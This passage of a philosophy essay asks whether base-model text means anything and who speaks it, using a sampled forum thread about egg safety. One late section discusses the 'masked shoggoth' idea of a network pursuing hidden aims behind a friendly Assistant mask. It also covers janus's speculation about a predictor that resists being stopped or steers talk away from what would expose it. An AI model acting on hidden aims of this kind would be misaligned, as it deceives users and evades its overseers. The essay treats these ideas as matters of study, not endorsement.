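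Knapp and Michaels argued that a text's meaning is simply what its author intended, so without an intention there is nothing to interpret. In their view, a shape that nobody intended only resembles the word "slumber", as a cloud can resemble a camel. They were responding to critics who disagreed about whether to interpret a text by its author's intention or by the rules of the language, but who all assumed that it would still be a text without the intention.

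Knapp and Michaels's position differs from that of the stochastic parrots paper. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, an essay on literary theory and language models, points out that Bender and colleagues want words to be grounded in intent because they regard meaning and intent as separate things, which Knapp and Michaels deny. Knapp and Michaels also did not rule out that a machine could write. In 1982 they said their example could not settle whether computers have intentions, only that a computer without any would not be using language. They returned to the subject in 2023, when language models had made the example less fanciful. Their position implies that what ChatGPT produces is not really text, and that readers who find meaning in it are deluded, though perhaps harmlessly.

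The wave is a poor match for a base model in one respect. If a wave leaves eight lines of Wordsworth in the sand, it does so by coincidence, and nothing about Wordsworth or the English language explains the shape of the marks. But a base model writes "nurse" after "I'm a" because people have used the word "nurse" in sentences like this. Knapp and Michaels can reply that a cause is not an intention, since erosion is a cause too. Some philosophers, however, think the right kind of cause is enough to make something a word.

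### Words with a history

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) begins with a similar accident. At a picnic, some ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it.

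All Luke knows about Peano comes from one sentence he read, and that sentence was wrong. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better. He is still mistaken about Peano, though, so his beliefs can't be what connects the name to the man. According to *externalism*, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to him. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe externalism as the view that things outside the speaker's mind determine what our words are about. In Putnam's example, ordinary speakers may be unable to tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still refers to elms when they use it, because they rely on people who know about trees to tell the difference.

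Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the argument from form. They argue that the words in a model's training text are more than bare forms because they have histories. Those histories fix what the words refer to, whether or not the model has any access to them. If so, "nurse" and "eggs" in marigold72's reply could refer to nurses and eggs even though the network has had no contact with either.

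The reply works only if the model belongs, in the relevant sense, to the community that uses the words. Mandelkern and Linzen have no decisive argument that it does, but they think it looks closer to Luke than to the ants. A sceptic can still insist that the model must intend to use a word as other people use it. Mandelkern and Linzen think this would be a slight intention, of a kind that small children have. They leave open whether a model could have it, though they mention Jacob Andreas's suggestion that models learn to represent writers' intentions in order to predict their text.

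Hattiangadi and Schoubye insist that a word's history determines what it refers to only if whoever uses the word also intends to keep that reference. They cite Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark. When he calls the aardvark by that name, he isn't referring to the emperor, although he got the name from people who were.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that is less troubling for an externalist. Imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the syntax of English but a very different interpretation. A model trained on its writings would plausibly end up with the same parameters and produce the same strings as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare models to libraries and think a model's output is causally sensitive to whether people could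 understand it. But externalists expect cases like English\*. Putnam described a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Its inhabitants call it "water", and their word refers to that liquid while ours refers to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. If two people with the same beliefs can mean different things by "water", then two models with the same parameters can produce words that refer to different things.

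### Meaning without communicative intentions

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as a choice between three propositions that cannot all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, it could be meaningful only if chatbots had communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Bender and colleagues, deny that the talk is meaningful. In work from 2025, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever accept that it is meaningful and credit ChatGPT with intentions, beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić instead reject the premise that meaningful output requires communicative intentions, for people as well as chatbots.

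Their evidence comes partly from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because she said something false about rats, even though she didn't intend to mention them. In another case, a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm", but sends the message to a hospital nurse. If the nurse then gives a patient a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. It would be bizarre to say that the message only seemed to mean something.

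Stone and Stojnić hold that a sound or mark is a particular word because of the process that produced it. A speaker selects an item from a mental vocabulary, quickly and unconsciously, and sometimes selects the wrong one. That item traces back through a chain of learners to the first use of the word. For example, English has two words spelled "racket". The one for the sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, and the one for the noise to Middle English. Stone and Stojnić argue that a language model also acquires such items from people's writing and selects among them as it generates text. An ocean wave does neither, so they agree with Knapp and Michaels that the marks it leaves are not words. Stone and Stojnić would say this is because the wave lacks a vocabulary with the right history, whereas Knapp and Michaels would say it is because the wave lacks an intention.

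Stone and Stojnić also answer the worry about pronouns. They discuss a sentence by the linguist Andrew Kehler, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make sense. They still do so if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention determined whom "her" refers to, the explanation ought to settle the matter. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of the language determine the reference, based on how the two halves of the sentence are connected. They accept that extending this account to the other ways meaning depends on context will take much more work.

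The slips show that a word can have its meaning even when the speaker didn't intend to use it. They are weaker evidence about something that never has any intentions. The quiz contestant was trying to say something, and one could argue that her slip counts as English only because she normally means what she says. Stone and Stojnić compare the chatbot to a chess program, whose output we treat as chess moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules. The comparison helps with "eggs" and "weeks", whose meaning doesn't depend on who uses them, but it helps less with a word like "I".

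Another reason they want the output to be meaningful is that it is hard to criticize otherwise. They discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, and praised lines that were not in them. To call these statements false, we have to treat them as meaningful. The same applies to the nurse's line if the asker's eggs are bad and we want to call the line wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that it is false on its most natural interpretation. The practical difference is small, because this would be enough for a moderator deciding whether to delete the post.

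### What each side denies

Stone and Stojnić write about chatbots, but their argument relies on word histories and sensitivity to context, which come from training on text, and a base model is trained on text too. Some philosophers think the later training of chatbots makes a difference. Søgaard's survey of the debate shows where these philosophers fit. He asks whether a model has *inferential semantics*, a grasp of how pieces of text bear on one another, and *referential semantics*, a connection between words and things.

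Søgaard places Bender and Koller among those who deny that models have either inferential or referential semantics, though he suspects they would grant the inferential kind if pressed. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think models have inferential semantics but not reference. Others, including Søgaard in earlier work, think reference can come from inside the network, because its arrangement of concepts resembles the arrangement of things closely enough for researchers to match the two. Mandelkern and Linzen trace reference to the chain of people who used the words, as do Cappelen and Dever. Patrick Butlin restricts reference to chatbots, which, unlike base models, learn from people's responses. Søgaard himself holds a sixth view, that both base models and chatbots have both kinds of semantics, and that reference comes partly from inside the network and partly from the chain of users.

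Some of Søgaard's evidence is about translation. Researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary by lining up the internal representations of two languages, without any translated examples. He thinks this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words. Bender and Koller suggested that if models that had only seen each language separately could translate accurately, this might show that translating doesn't require understanding. The dictionary result alone doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what understanding is.

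Against Butlin, Søgaard imagines a base model so good at dialogue that training with human feedback changes none of its parameters, so the resulting chatbot is identical to the base model. If people copy both, Butlin's view implies that some of the identical copies understand language and others don't, which Søgaard finds absurd. But anyone who accepts the story of Luke and the ants already accepts that identical strings can differ because of their pasts, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money. The objection is more convincing against a claim about what a model understands than against one about what its words refer to. Søgaard assumes that producing meaningful words and understanding them depend on the same capacities, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen, and Stone and Stojnić, distinguish whether words have meaning from whether whatever produced them understands them.

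People often confuse three claims about a continuation: that its words have no meaning, that the passage they make up has no meaning, and that nobody meant it. A shuffled line such as "weeks nurse fine three" has meaningful words but no meaning as a whole. The quiz contestant's sentence about rats has a meaning, but she didn't mean it.

| | Do the words have meaning? | Does the passage? | Did the system mean it? |
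|---|---|---|---|
| Knapp and Michaels | Not without an intention | Not without an intention | Only if it has intentions |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | No | No |
| Bender and Koller | Yes, by their own definition of conventional meaning | Yes, by the same definition | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Probably | Probably, if its words refer | Left open |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | Yes | Not required |

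Bender and Koller's relation $C$, by definition, pairs "Cool idea, great job!" with its conventional meaning in English regardless of who sends the telegram. They describe A as working out that meaning. If their argument succeeds, it shows that the octopus doesn't understand or mean his reply, but not that the reply is meaningless.

In the same way, the words of the nurse's line and the line as a whole have a meaning, even if nobody meant it. "Nurse", "fine" and "weeks" come from people who used them to talk about nurses, health and time. English grammar combines them into advice that conflicts with the reply in another run, "I'm not risking it, and neither should you." The line has this meaning whether or not anybody wanted to reassure the asker.

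The asker can't safely treat the mention of her job as a reason to trust her, because that inference depends on somebody having chosen to mention it.

The word "I" remains a difficulty even for someone who accepts that the words have their public meanings. In English, "I" ordinarily refers to whoever is speaking. The word's history establishes that rule, but not whom "I" refers to in this thread, so we know what kind of claim "I'm a nurse" is but not whom it is about. If the rules of discourse can fix a pronoun's reference without anyone's intention, as Stone and Stojnić think, "I" might well refer to marigold72, whose username appears directly before the colon.

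## The view that the character in the text is the speaker

If "I" in the nurse's line refers to marigold72, then the simplest answer to who called the eggs fine is marigold72. This answer has two forms. In the *fictional form*, marigold72 said it in the sense that Dr Watson tells most of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Watson never existed, but readers imagine him telling them. In the *realist form*, the sampling produced something that has a view about eggs, or at least a state that works much like one, for as long as the page goes on. Someone who accepts only the fictional form can still agree with Bender and Koller that nobody meant anything by the line, whereas a realist has a candidate for who meant it.

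### Making believe that someone is talking

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless on most theories of meaning. Yet people ask a chatbot when a film starts and get to the cinema on time. Mallory thinks these people are playing a game of make-believe, in the philosopher Kendall Walton's sense, rather than being deluded.

In Walton's theory, something is fictional if the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. When children agree that the floor is lava, they are supposed to imagine that stepping off the sofa would burn them. The floor is a *prop*, a real object whose properties help determine what the players imagine. A prop doesn't need a maker who intended it for the game. An actor can use a banana to stab Caesar, even if the farmer grew it for some other purpose. Walton also imagined cracks in a rock that happen to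 spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. The reader in his example enjoys the story despite knowing that nobody wrote it. Knapp and Michaels, by contrast, thought that a walker who attributed the poem on the beach to erosion would no longer see a poem there.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a therapist called DOCTOR, mostly by turning patients' statements back into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum saw this as delusion. Mallory doubts it, because if she had really believed the computer contained a new kind of person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play and would rather not have a colleague watching. On his account, ELIZA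 produced strings of letters, and it was fictional that DOCTOR asked her questions. Mallory also distinguishes the character from the software, since Siri has stayed the same character while engineers changed the program.

Mallory defines "chatbot" broadly enough to include any technology that generates text in an existing language, so his account covers base models. But Weizenbaum's secretary had a part in the game, as DOCTOR's patient, while someone who reads the egg thread has none, because the people in it are talking to each other. She is more like Walton's reader at the rock, or anyone who reads a novel made up of letters. The theory easily fits this case, since Walton devised it for the arts.

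The fictional form of the view works less well when nobody is playing a game of make-believe. Mallory describes the character as appearing during a game that a person plays with the software. If an engineer samples ten thousand forum threads and deletes them unread, it seems that nobody spoke in them, even fictionally. A defender could reply that an unopened novel is in the same position. A reader who finds the egg thread online and takes it for a real one isn't making believe either, as Mallory concedes about people who unknowingly argue with bots on Twitter. They have a false belief about who wrote the text, and the fictional form doesn't describe what they are doing.

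The account explains how a reader who does know where the thread came from might learn something from it. Walton pointed out that we sometimes make believe to find out about the real world. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine a boot and then know where to look on the map. Similarly, a reader can imagine a nurse giving advice and learn a fact about eggs, provided the network is reliable on the subject. Mallory leaves reliability to a separate study of each system.

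He insists that fictional truth is no more a kind of truth than a fake Breughel is a kind of Breughel. So on the fictional version of the view, it is only fictional that marigold72 said the eggs were fine. This describes well how an informed reader treats the page, but it doesn't mean that a speaker actually exists.

### A character with beliefs of its own

Marks and colleagues appear to go further. They gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a short story, and it wrote the rest. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice president job. David has secretly been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance. Marks and colleagues argue that a model can't continue such a story without modelling what Linda and David believe and want. They call it "sensible" to discuss these characters'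 beliefs and goals, although it may be "fraught" to attribute any to the network.

A fictionalist could accept all of this. It is also sensible to say that Hamlet believes Claudius is behind the curtain, and nobody thinks this makes Hamlet real. Finding David's ambition represented inside the network doesn't do much to show that he is real either. A biographer's notes may represent Napoleon's ambition in detail, but the notes aren't ambitious. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, add that even if researchers found a clear representation of a belief in a network, it wouldn't be obvious whether the belief was the system's own or one it attributed to a character.

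The realist therefore needs an account of belief that a character can satisfy. According to *interpretivism*, a system believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Most philosophers think this requires too little. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers applies the definition to a new term instead. In his *quasi-interpretivism*, a system has a *quasi-belief* that $p$ if its behaviour is interpretable, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes $p$. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. Because he is only defining new terms, he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain layout and quasi-desires to travel all over it.

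Chalmers also asks which entity has the quasi-beliefs when someone talks to a chatbot. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post that quotes his paper at length, sets out the candidates he rejects. He rejects the model because its parameters are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them. He rejects a particular machine because the service may send each message in a conversation to a different one. He also rejects a virtual instance, a running copy of the model that can move between machines, because the company may switch models during a conversation without the user losing the sense of talking to the same interlocutor. Chalmers settles on a memory thread, a series of separate bits of processing, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. The text of the conversation serves roughly as a memory.

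This works for a chatbot because one character gives all the replies. On the egg page, a single memory thread produces the asker's worry, marigold72's reassurance and the moderator's warning. If the quasi-beliefs belonged to the thread, it would quasi-believe both that the eggs were safe and that they weren't. A realist about marigold72 has to attribute her quasi-beliefs to something smaller than the thread, such as whatever pattern the posts under her name share.

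Chalmers probably would not agree. Berger and Dung report that he links the difference between role-playing a character and realizing it to how persistent the character is. If a system never drops a character, it realizes that character and has the character's quasi-beliefs. But a base model drops marigold72 whenever another member posts.

*On and Contra Chalmers* objects that quasi-beliefs are too fragile to be of much use, because telling a chatbot to act as a villain instantly reverses them. It concludes that they are heavily context-dependent predictions and don't amount to a psychological state. This is a fair objection to attributing quasi-beliefs to the model, but it has less force if they belong to the characters, because the villain then has its own quasi-beliefs and the helpful assistant's haven't changed.

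### Two minds or four

The philosophers Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the characters in conversations with language models plausibly have minds if Daniel Dennett's account of minds is right. They don't argue for Dennett's account, and they leave open whether the characters are conscious. The account relies on his idea of a *real pattern*. In the Game of Life, a simple rule switches the squares of a grid on and off, and a shape called a glider travels across it. We could predict the grid by working out every square, but following the glider is far quicker, and for Dennett this makes the glider real. Similarly, he holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them allows efficient, accurate and robust predictions that we couldn't get from a lower-level description.

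One objection to this view is that it would also give minds to the characters in any game. Keeling and Street describe two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from the Queen's desire for order at court. He can predict it equally well from Roberta's beliefs about the Queen and Roberta's wish to keep the game going, which also help him predict what Roberta will do if she steps out of character to argue about the rules. The players' two minds are therefore enough to explain the game, without adding minds for the characters. Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because the network has no unified psychology of its own that could explain the chatbot's behavior in place of the character's beliefs and desires.

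On this view, Linda and David might have minds if a base model wrote their story, but not if a human novelist wrote the same sentences, because her intentions would then explain what they do. Realists can accept this strange result, just as externalists accept that Luke and the ants produced the same sentence but only Luke said something. But the realists' position then depends heavily on there being nobody behind the text, and anyone who suspects a hidden agent there will say that this agent is another Roberta.

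Keeling and Street also accept that some characters are too thin to need a mind. If a user types "You are a pirate" and gets a few stock phrases, the instruction and the fact that the program predicts text are enough to explain them. The same is probably true of marigold72, who has written only one line. The case for her having a mind would be stronger after fifty posts in which she had fallen out with the moderator and changed her opinion about freezing egg whites.

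### Three pages and their speakers

On a forum page, the character is the natural choice of speaker, because each post has a username and nobody is presented as telling the whole story. The fictional form of the view gives each post its own speaker. The realist form could do the same, although Keeling and Street write about minds that arise between a user and a model. They allow a second model to take the user's place, and their argument doesn't clearly rule out one network supplying both sides. If it can, the number of minds on the page would depend on how many of the forum's members had become more than stock characters.

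Many web pages have no named author. Suppose a base model continues the heading "Storing eggs" with "Eggs keep for three weeks. Do not wash them." This text has no "I" and no character who could be the speaker. Mallory holds that reading text as meaningful means treating it as the work of a human-like agent, so his reader would have to imagine one with no particular age or occupation. It isn't clear that people do this when they read storage instructions, whether on a web page or an egg carton. The realist can find a quasi-belief about eggs, because quasi-beliefs are easy to attribute, and Chalmers's memory thread could be what has it, since the text has only one voice. But attributing a belief to this voice helps us predict almost nothing that we couldn't predict from the heading, so by Keeling and Street's standard there is no mind here.

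A *narrator* who isn't a character in it tells the story of Linda and David. Only the narrator can be telling us that David had been pursuing the job, since Linda doesn't know and David is hiding it. Suppose the story went on with David telling Linda, "I gave you a glowing reference." In stories of this kind, readers ordinarily take what the narrator relates to be what happened, and the narrator has already called the reference lukewarm, so they will conclude that David is lying. The fictional form of the view can easily account for this, since readers can imagine David saying one thing and a narrator telling them another. The realist can credit David with a quasi-belief that the reference was lukewarm and a quasi-desire that Linda think otherwise. The narrator is harder to treat as a mind, because it does nothing except tell the story and knows what two people are privately thinking.

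David might narrate the story himself, insisting that he treated Linda fairly but letting slip details that show he didn't. Readers who notice will conclude that someone other than David arranged this. Literary critics call this figure the *implied author*, the writer whom readers infer from the work as a whole, distinct from both the narrator and the living person who wrote it.

Marks and colleagues think a base model has to model such an author too. In their example, a character says that water boils at 50°C, and the author may have intended the mistake or may not have known better. They also describe stories like *Breaking Bad*, whose hero becomes corrupted without planning to. The direction of the plot isn't part of his psychology, and they attribute it either to an implicit author or to the narrative itself.

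David speaks his own lines and the narrator speaks the rest, so the implied author is a poor candidate for the speaker of any one sentence, but a better candidate for whoever arranged the whole text. The implied author also creates a problem for the realist, because a reader who senses that the author is preparing David's downfall can predict the next page better than one who knows only what David wants. If the implied author's aims explain both David's behaviour and the turns of plot he doesn't foresee, then the argument for replacing the Queen's mind with Roberta's should also replace David's with the implied author's. This problem doesn't arise for the members of the cooking forum, because a real forum thread has no single author whose plan a reader could infer.

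### When the page ends

For a fictionalist, nothing happens to marigold72 when the text stops, just as closing the book doesn't kill Watson. Another reader can start the game again later. Realists have to decide how long she lasts. Keeling and Street hold that a character the network could produce but hasn't is only a potential mind, which becomes actual when its traits appear in an interaction. On their view, marigold72 presumably becomes merely potential again when the text moves on to meringues.

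She may also change before the page ends. Keeling and Street compare gradual change in a character to a person growing up, but they think a new character may have replaced the old one if a user's message suddenly transforms an assistant's behaviour. A forum page could contain either kind of change under a single username. When marigold72 comes back after a month as a gleeful troll, she is the same character on their account only if the troll's attitudes developed from the nurse's in the right way.

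The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a chatbot's character has any such continuity. Ten replies may come from ten data centres, connected only by a written record, and he compares this to one doctor taking over from another with the clinical notes. Keeling and Street answer that two running copies of a model are more like two doctors with identical memories and dispositions. They also mention the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role passed from one man to the next.

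Their answer also applies to base models, but it makes continuity very easy to achieve. An engineer can save the egg page and continue it twice. In one continuation marigold72 apologizes for her advice, and in the other she defends it. Both follow equally well from the first post, so the realist must either choose between them without a reason or say that one nurse has become two. A fictionalist can avoid this choice by calling them alternative sequels.

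### The painted nurse

The most natural objection to this view is that a nurse depicted in text doesn't speak, just as a nurse in a painting doesn't. A painter can give the nurse an open mouth and letter her words on a scroll, and nobody will think that she has told them anything. A base model uses sentences instead of paint, but it still only depicts her speaking.

Keeling and Street consider a similar objection. In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck, alone on a desert island, makes a companion of a volleyball with a painted face, which he calls Wilson. They agree that Wilson has no mind but argue that a simulated character, unlike Wilson, "answers back". Suppose Chuck's brother joins him, and each privately predicts what Wilson will do next. Wilson's behavior can't bring their predictions into agreement, because the ball only moves when something pushes it. But two people who disagree about whether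 a chatbot's character will refuse a request can make the request and check their predictions against the same reply.

A base model's characters can pass a similar test. A researcher could add a post to the egg page under the asker's name, saying that the eggs are five weeks old, and then sample marigold72's reply. If she tells the asker to throw them away, her reply is what we would expect from someone who thinks that eggs last three weeks. A nurse in a painting or a printed novel cannot respond to new information in this way.

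The test needs someone to ask the question, though. If the software samples the page once and nobody touches it again, marigold72 replies only to posts generated by the same network. Shanahan thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as we move from a bare model to systems that do more. He accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity". The character on an untouched page isn't much more active than that.

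It is also unclear how much answering back proves, since DOCTOR did it too. Keeling and Street could reply that DOCTOR's rules explain its questions so well that positing a mind would add nothing to the explanation. This would not persuade Mallory, who observes that characters in recent video games have deeper motives and more expressive faces than Pac-Man, which makes them more convincing but no more real. The two sides could agree on every reply marigold72 would give and still disagree about whether being predictable in this way is enough for having a mind. Keeling and Street assume for the sake of argument that it is, and Chalmers avoids the question by adding "quasi".

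With Chalmers's prefix "quasi-", the realist can at least explain the nurse's line by saying that she mentions her job because she quasi-wants the asker to trust her. A painted nurse has no such pattern of behaviour to interpret. But realism has an awkward result for the words "I'm a nurse". They may well be true in the fiction, because readers are to imagine that marigold72 works on a ward. If "I" refers instead to a real pattern that came into existence on a web page, the words are false, because that pattern has never had a job.

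## The view that a real speaker stands behind the text

A painter may paint a nurse in order to tell people something, although the painted nurse can't tell anyone anything. Someone who thinks marigold72 isn't real enough to have said that the eggs were fine may likewise look for a real speaker behind her. The network could be that speaker if it is the kind of thing that can want to play a part. Otherwise the speaker would have to be human, either one of the people who wrote the training text or the person who prompted the model, chose a continuation and published it.

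### A network that wants to play roles

According to Janus, the writer Gwern remarked that people who use GPT a lot come to see it as an agent only interested in playing many roles. The argument from Sarah's and Bob's pages doesn't rule out such an agent, since an actor can play a scientist and then a crank without contradicting herself.

Janus answered by asking how an agent that valued correct prediction would behave. Such an agent should make text easier to predict whenever it could, so it might have the members of the cooking forum stop arguing and recite the alphabet. It should also want to become a better predictor and resist anyone who tried to stop it predicting. Janus thought any of this would be very surprising in GPT, because GPT's training never scores the effects of what it writes.

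Janus contrasted this with a kind of image generator called a GAN, whose training does score the network's own output. A second network tries to tell the generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. One GAN that drew anime characters always posed them with their hands out of sight, because hiding hands was easier than drawing them convincingly. A text generator trained this way might steer a conversation away from subjects that would expose it, and janus would be willing to call such a generator an agent that wants to role-play accurately.

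Training on prediction does encourage one kind of foresight. While processing a word, the network computes information that it can reuse when predicting later words, and training improves these computations partly because they help with those later predictions, as janus acknowledged in a footnote. But the network's predictions don't change the training text, so the network doesn't learn to choose words that make what follows easier to predict.

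The reply works better against an agent that wants to predict correctly than against one that wants to play roles, since the second wouldn't necessarily prefer easy roles. If the network wanted only to play whatever role the text called for, as faithfully as it could, it would write just what a predictor with no desires would write, and we couldn't tell the two apart by their continuations. Janus called the agent an epicycle at best, after the extra circles that astronomers once added to the planets' orbits. That is a good reason not to assume that the agent exists, but it doesn't rule the agent out. Janus also allowed that training might go wrong and leave a network with preferences about the effects of its output, but saw no particular reason why these would concern predicting text.

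Marks and colleagues describe a more sinister version of the hidden agent, the *masked shoggoth*. A shoggoth is an alien monster, and in a popular drawing it wears a mask that represents the friendly Assistant. On this view, the network has its own, possibly inscrutable, aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them. At the other extreme, they describe the network as an *operating system*, or simulation engine, which runs the Assistant without having any aims, so any goals that appear in the output belong to the characters.

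Marks and colleagues are unsure which picture fits assistants better. They say less about base models, but report that people usually regard them as having no agency of their own. In a footnote, they set aside the "especially extreme" view that a base model is already a shoggoth, with its predictions as the mask. Their discussion of alien aims also suggests that these are more likely to come from post-training. Networks that started from random parameters have learned superhuman chess by trial and error, without human games to imitate, so rewarding a network for what it does can give it goals that it didn't copy from any person. Post-training often includes rewards of this kind, but the training of a base model doesn't. Anyone who thinks a base model is a shoggoth therefore has to explain how it acquired aims that its training didn't reward.

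In one experiment, Marks and colleagues compared the same network before and after post-training. A user tells the model that it will work out a dice probability if a coin lands heads, or write a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The text stops during the user's turn, just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with fifty combinations of tasks that the assistant liked and disliked. The assistant usually favoured the result that led to the task it liked, whereas its base model typically gave each result a probability of around one half.

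This is some evidence that the assistant's preferences came from post-training. It's weaker evidence that the base model has no preferences, because Marks and colleagues chose tasks based on what the assistant liked, and an alien agent might not care about dice or poison. Even the assistant's bias needn't come from a shoggoth. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may instead carry over into everything the network writes.

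If a hidden agent did write the egg thread, it would be the animator, and also an author in the full sense, since it would choose the nurse's words for a reason. It still wouldn't automatically be the principal. Marks and colleagues mention an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors in the middle of the play. That demand expresses the actor's own position, but he isn't committed to anything Hamlet says in Shakespeare's lines. An agent that cared only about playing roles would never depart from the script in this way, and it would have no position on old eggs. So even if Gwern's agent exists, it didn't tell the asker that the eggs were safe.

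A shoggoth that wanted the asker to fall ill would be different, because it would be using the nurse's advice for its own ends. But its plan would depend on the asker not noticing it. Like Grice's man with the handkerchief, it would be trying to make someone believe something without *meaning* it in Grice's sense.

### The people who wrote the training text

Even if the network expresses no thoughts of its own, its text may still pass on what other people said. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view *bibliotechnism*. They develop it from a proposal by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. A library, unlike a librarian, has no beliefs and can't tell you anything itself, but you can learn from its books because their authors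 had something to say.

Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic from derivative meaning. A written word has *basic* meaning if something with beliefs, desires and intentions produced it directly, as when a biographer writes "Shakespeare". It has *derivative* meaning if it gets its meaning from words that have basic meaning. The name in the thousandth printed copy of the biography refers to Shakespeare derivatively. So would the name on a photocopy that nobody intended to make, produced when a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier.

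A language model writes sentences that aren't copies of anything, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how these could have derivative meaning. They first consider a program that picks single words at random from human writing. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they deny that the sentence as a whole means anything, because it is a fluke. They then imagine a program that swaps the names in a sentence someone wrote, so that it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564." This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever thought it, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. They argue that a language model preserves a broader property, *intelligibility*. A model trained on sensible text nearly always writes sensible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

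This helps to explain how the nurse's line can have its public meaning without any contribution from the network, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the training text are the line's speakers. Whoever wrote the original sentence about Shakespeare said when Shakespeare was born, but neither they nor anyone else said anything about Obama. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish what a written word refers to from what an agent refers to by using it, and they make their claim only about the words.

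The forum members whose posts helped train the network are authors of the nurse's line only in the sense that they contributed to its wording. None of them chose this combination of words, and someone who once wrote "you're fine" about a sprained ankle wasn't giving advice about eggs. The case for a real speaker would be stronger if the network had memorized a real nurse's post and reproduced it exactly. She would then be the author of the whole line, just as the biographer is the author of the photocopied page. But she wrote it to someone else about different eggs, which may have been fresher, so she could reasonably object if this asker held her to it.

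Lederman and Mahowald also raise a problem for the library comparison. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But probably nobody in the training text ever called him that, so the name can't have borrowed its reference from earlier uses, as "Shakespeare" does.

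They suggest a harder case, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts. For example, marigold72 might draw a carton of eggs, call the cracked egg Humphrey, and tell the asker to throw Humphrey away. No one who wrote the training text could have been referring to Humphrey, because the model had not yet drawn the carton.

The name's meaning might instead depend on what the model's builders intended. A precise thermometer can indicate a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat with people, and it would be odd if only the second team's model wrote meaningful text. They find it more promising to say that the name gets its meaning from readers, who can understand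 it whatever the builders intended. But readers would understand the same words just as well if the wind had written them in sand, and Lederman and Mahowald don't think those words would mean anything.

They find it simpler to suppose that the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. On an interpretivist theory of mind, the success of this explanation would be evidence that the model really has intentions, which would make it more like a librarian. They conclude only that, if models can do these tasks reliably, anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Establishing that reliability would take much more work.

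The game of twenty questions is a reason for even more caution. Most of what ChatGPT wrote about Starlight would also fit Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same revolutionary committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If we redrew ChatGPT's answer to who Starlight was many times and it sometimes named Saint-Just, it would be hard to maintain that ChatGPT had intended Robespierre from the start. And if there was an intention, it needn't have been the network's, since attributing it to marigold72 explains the name Humphrey equally well. If another forum member insists on calling the same egg Doris, this may even be the better explanation, because the network would otherwise have to intend both names.

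### The person who prompts, chooses and publishes

The remaining possibility is that the speaker is a person who uses the model as a head of state uses a speechwriter. *Participation* (2004) applies Goffman's scheme to a press secretary who reads out a statement. A speechwriter may be the statement's author, but the head of state is its principal, the party socially responsible for what the press secretary says.

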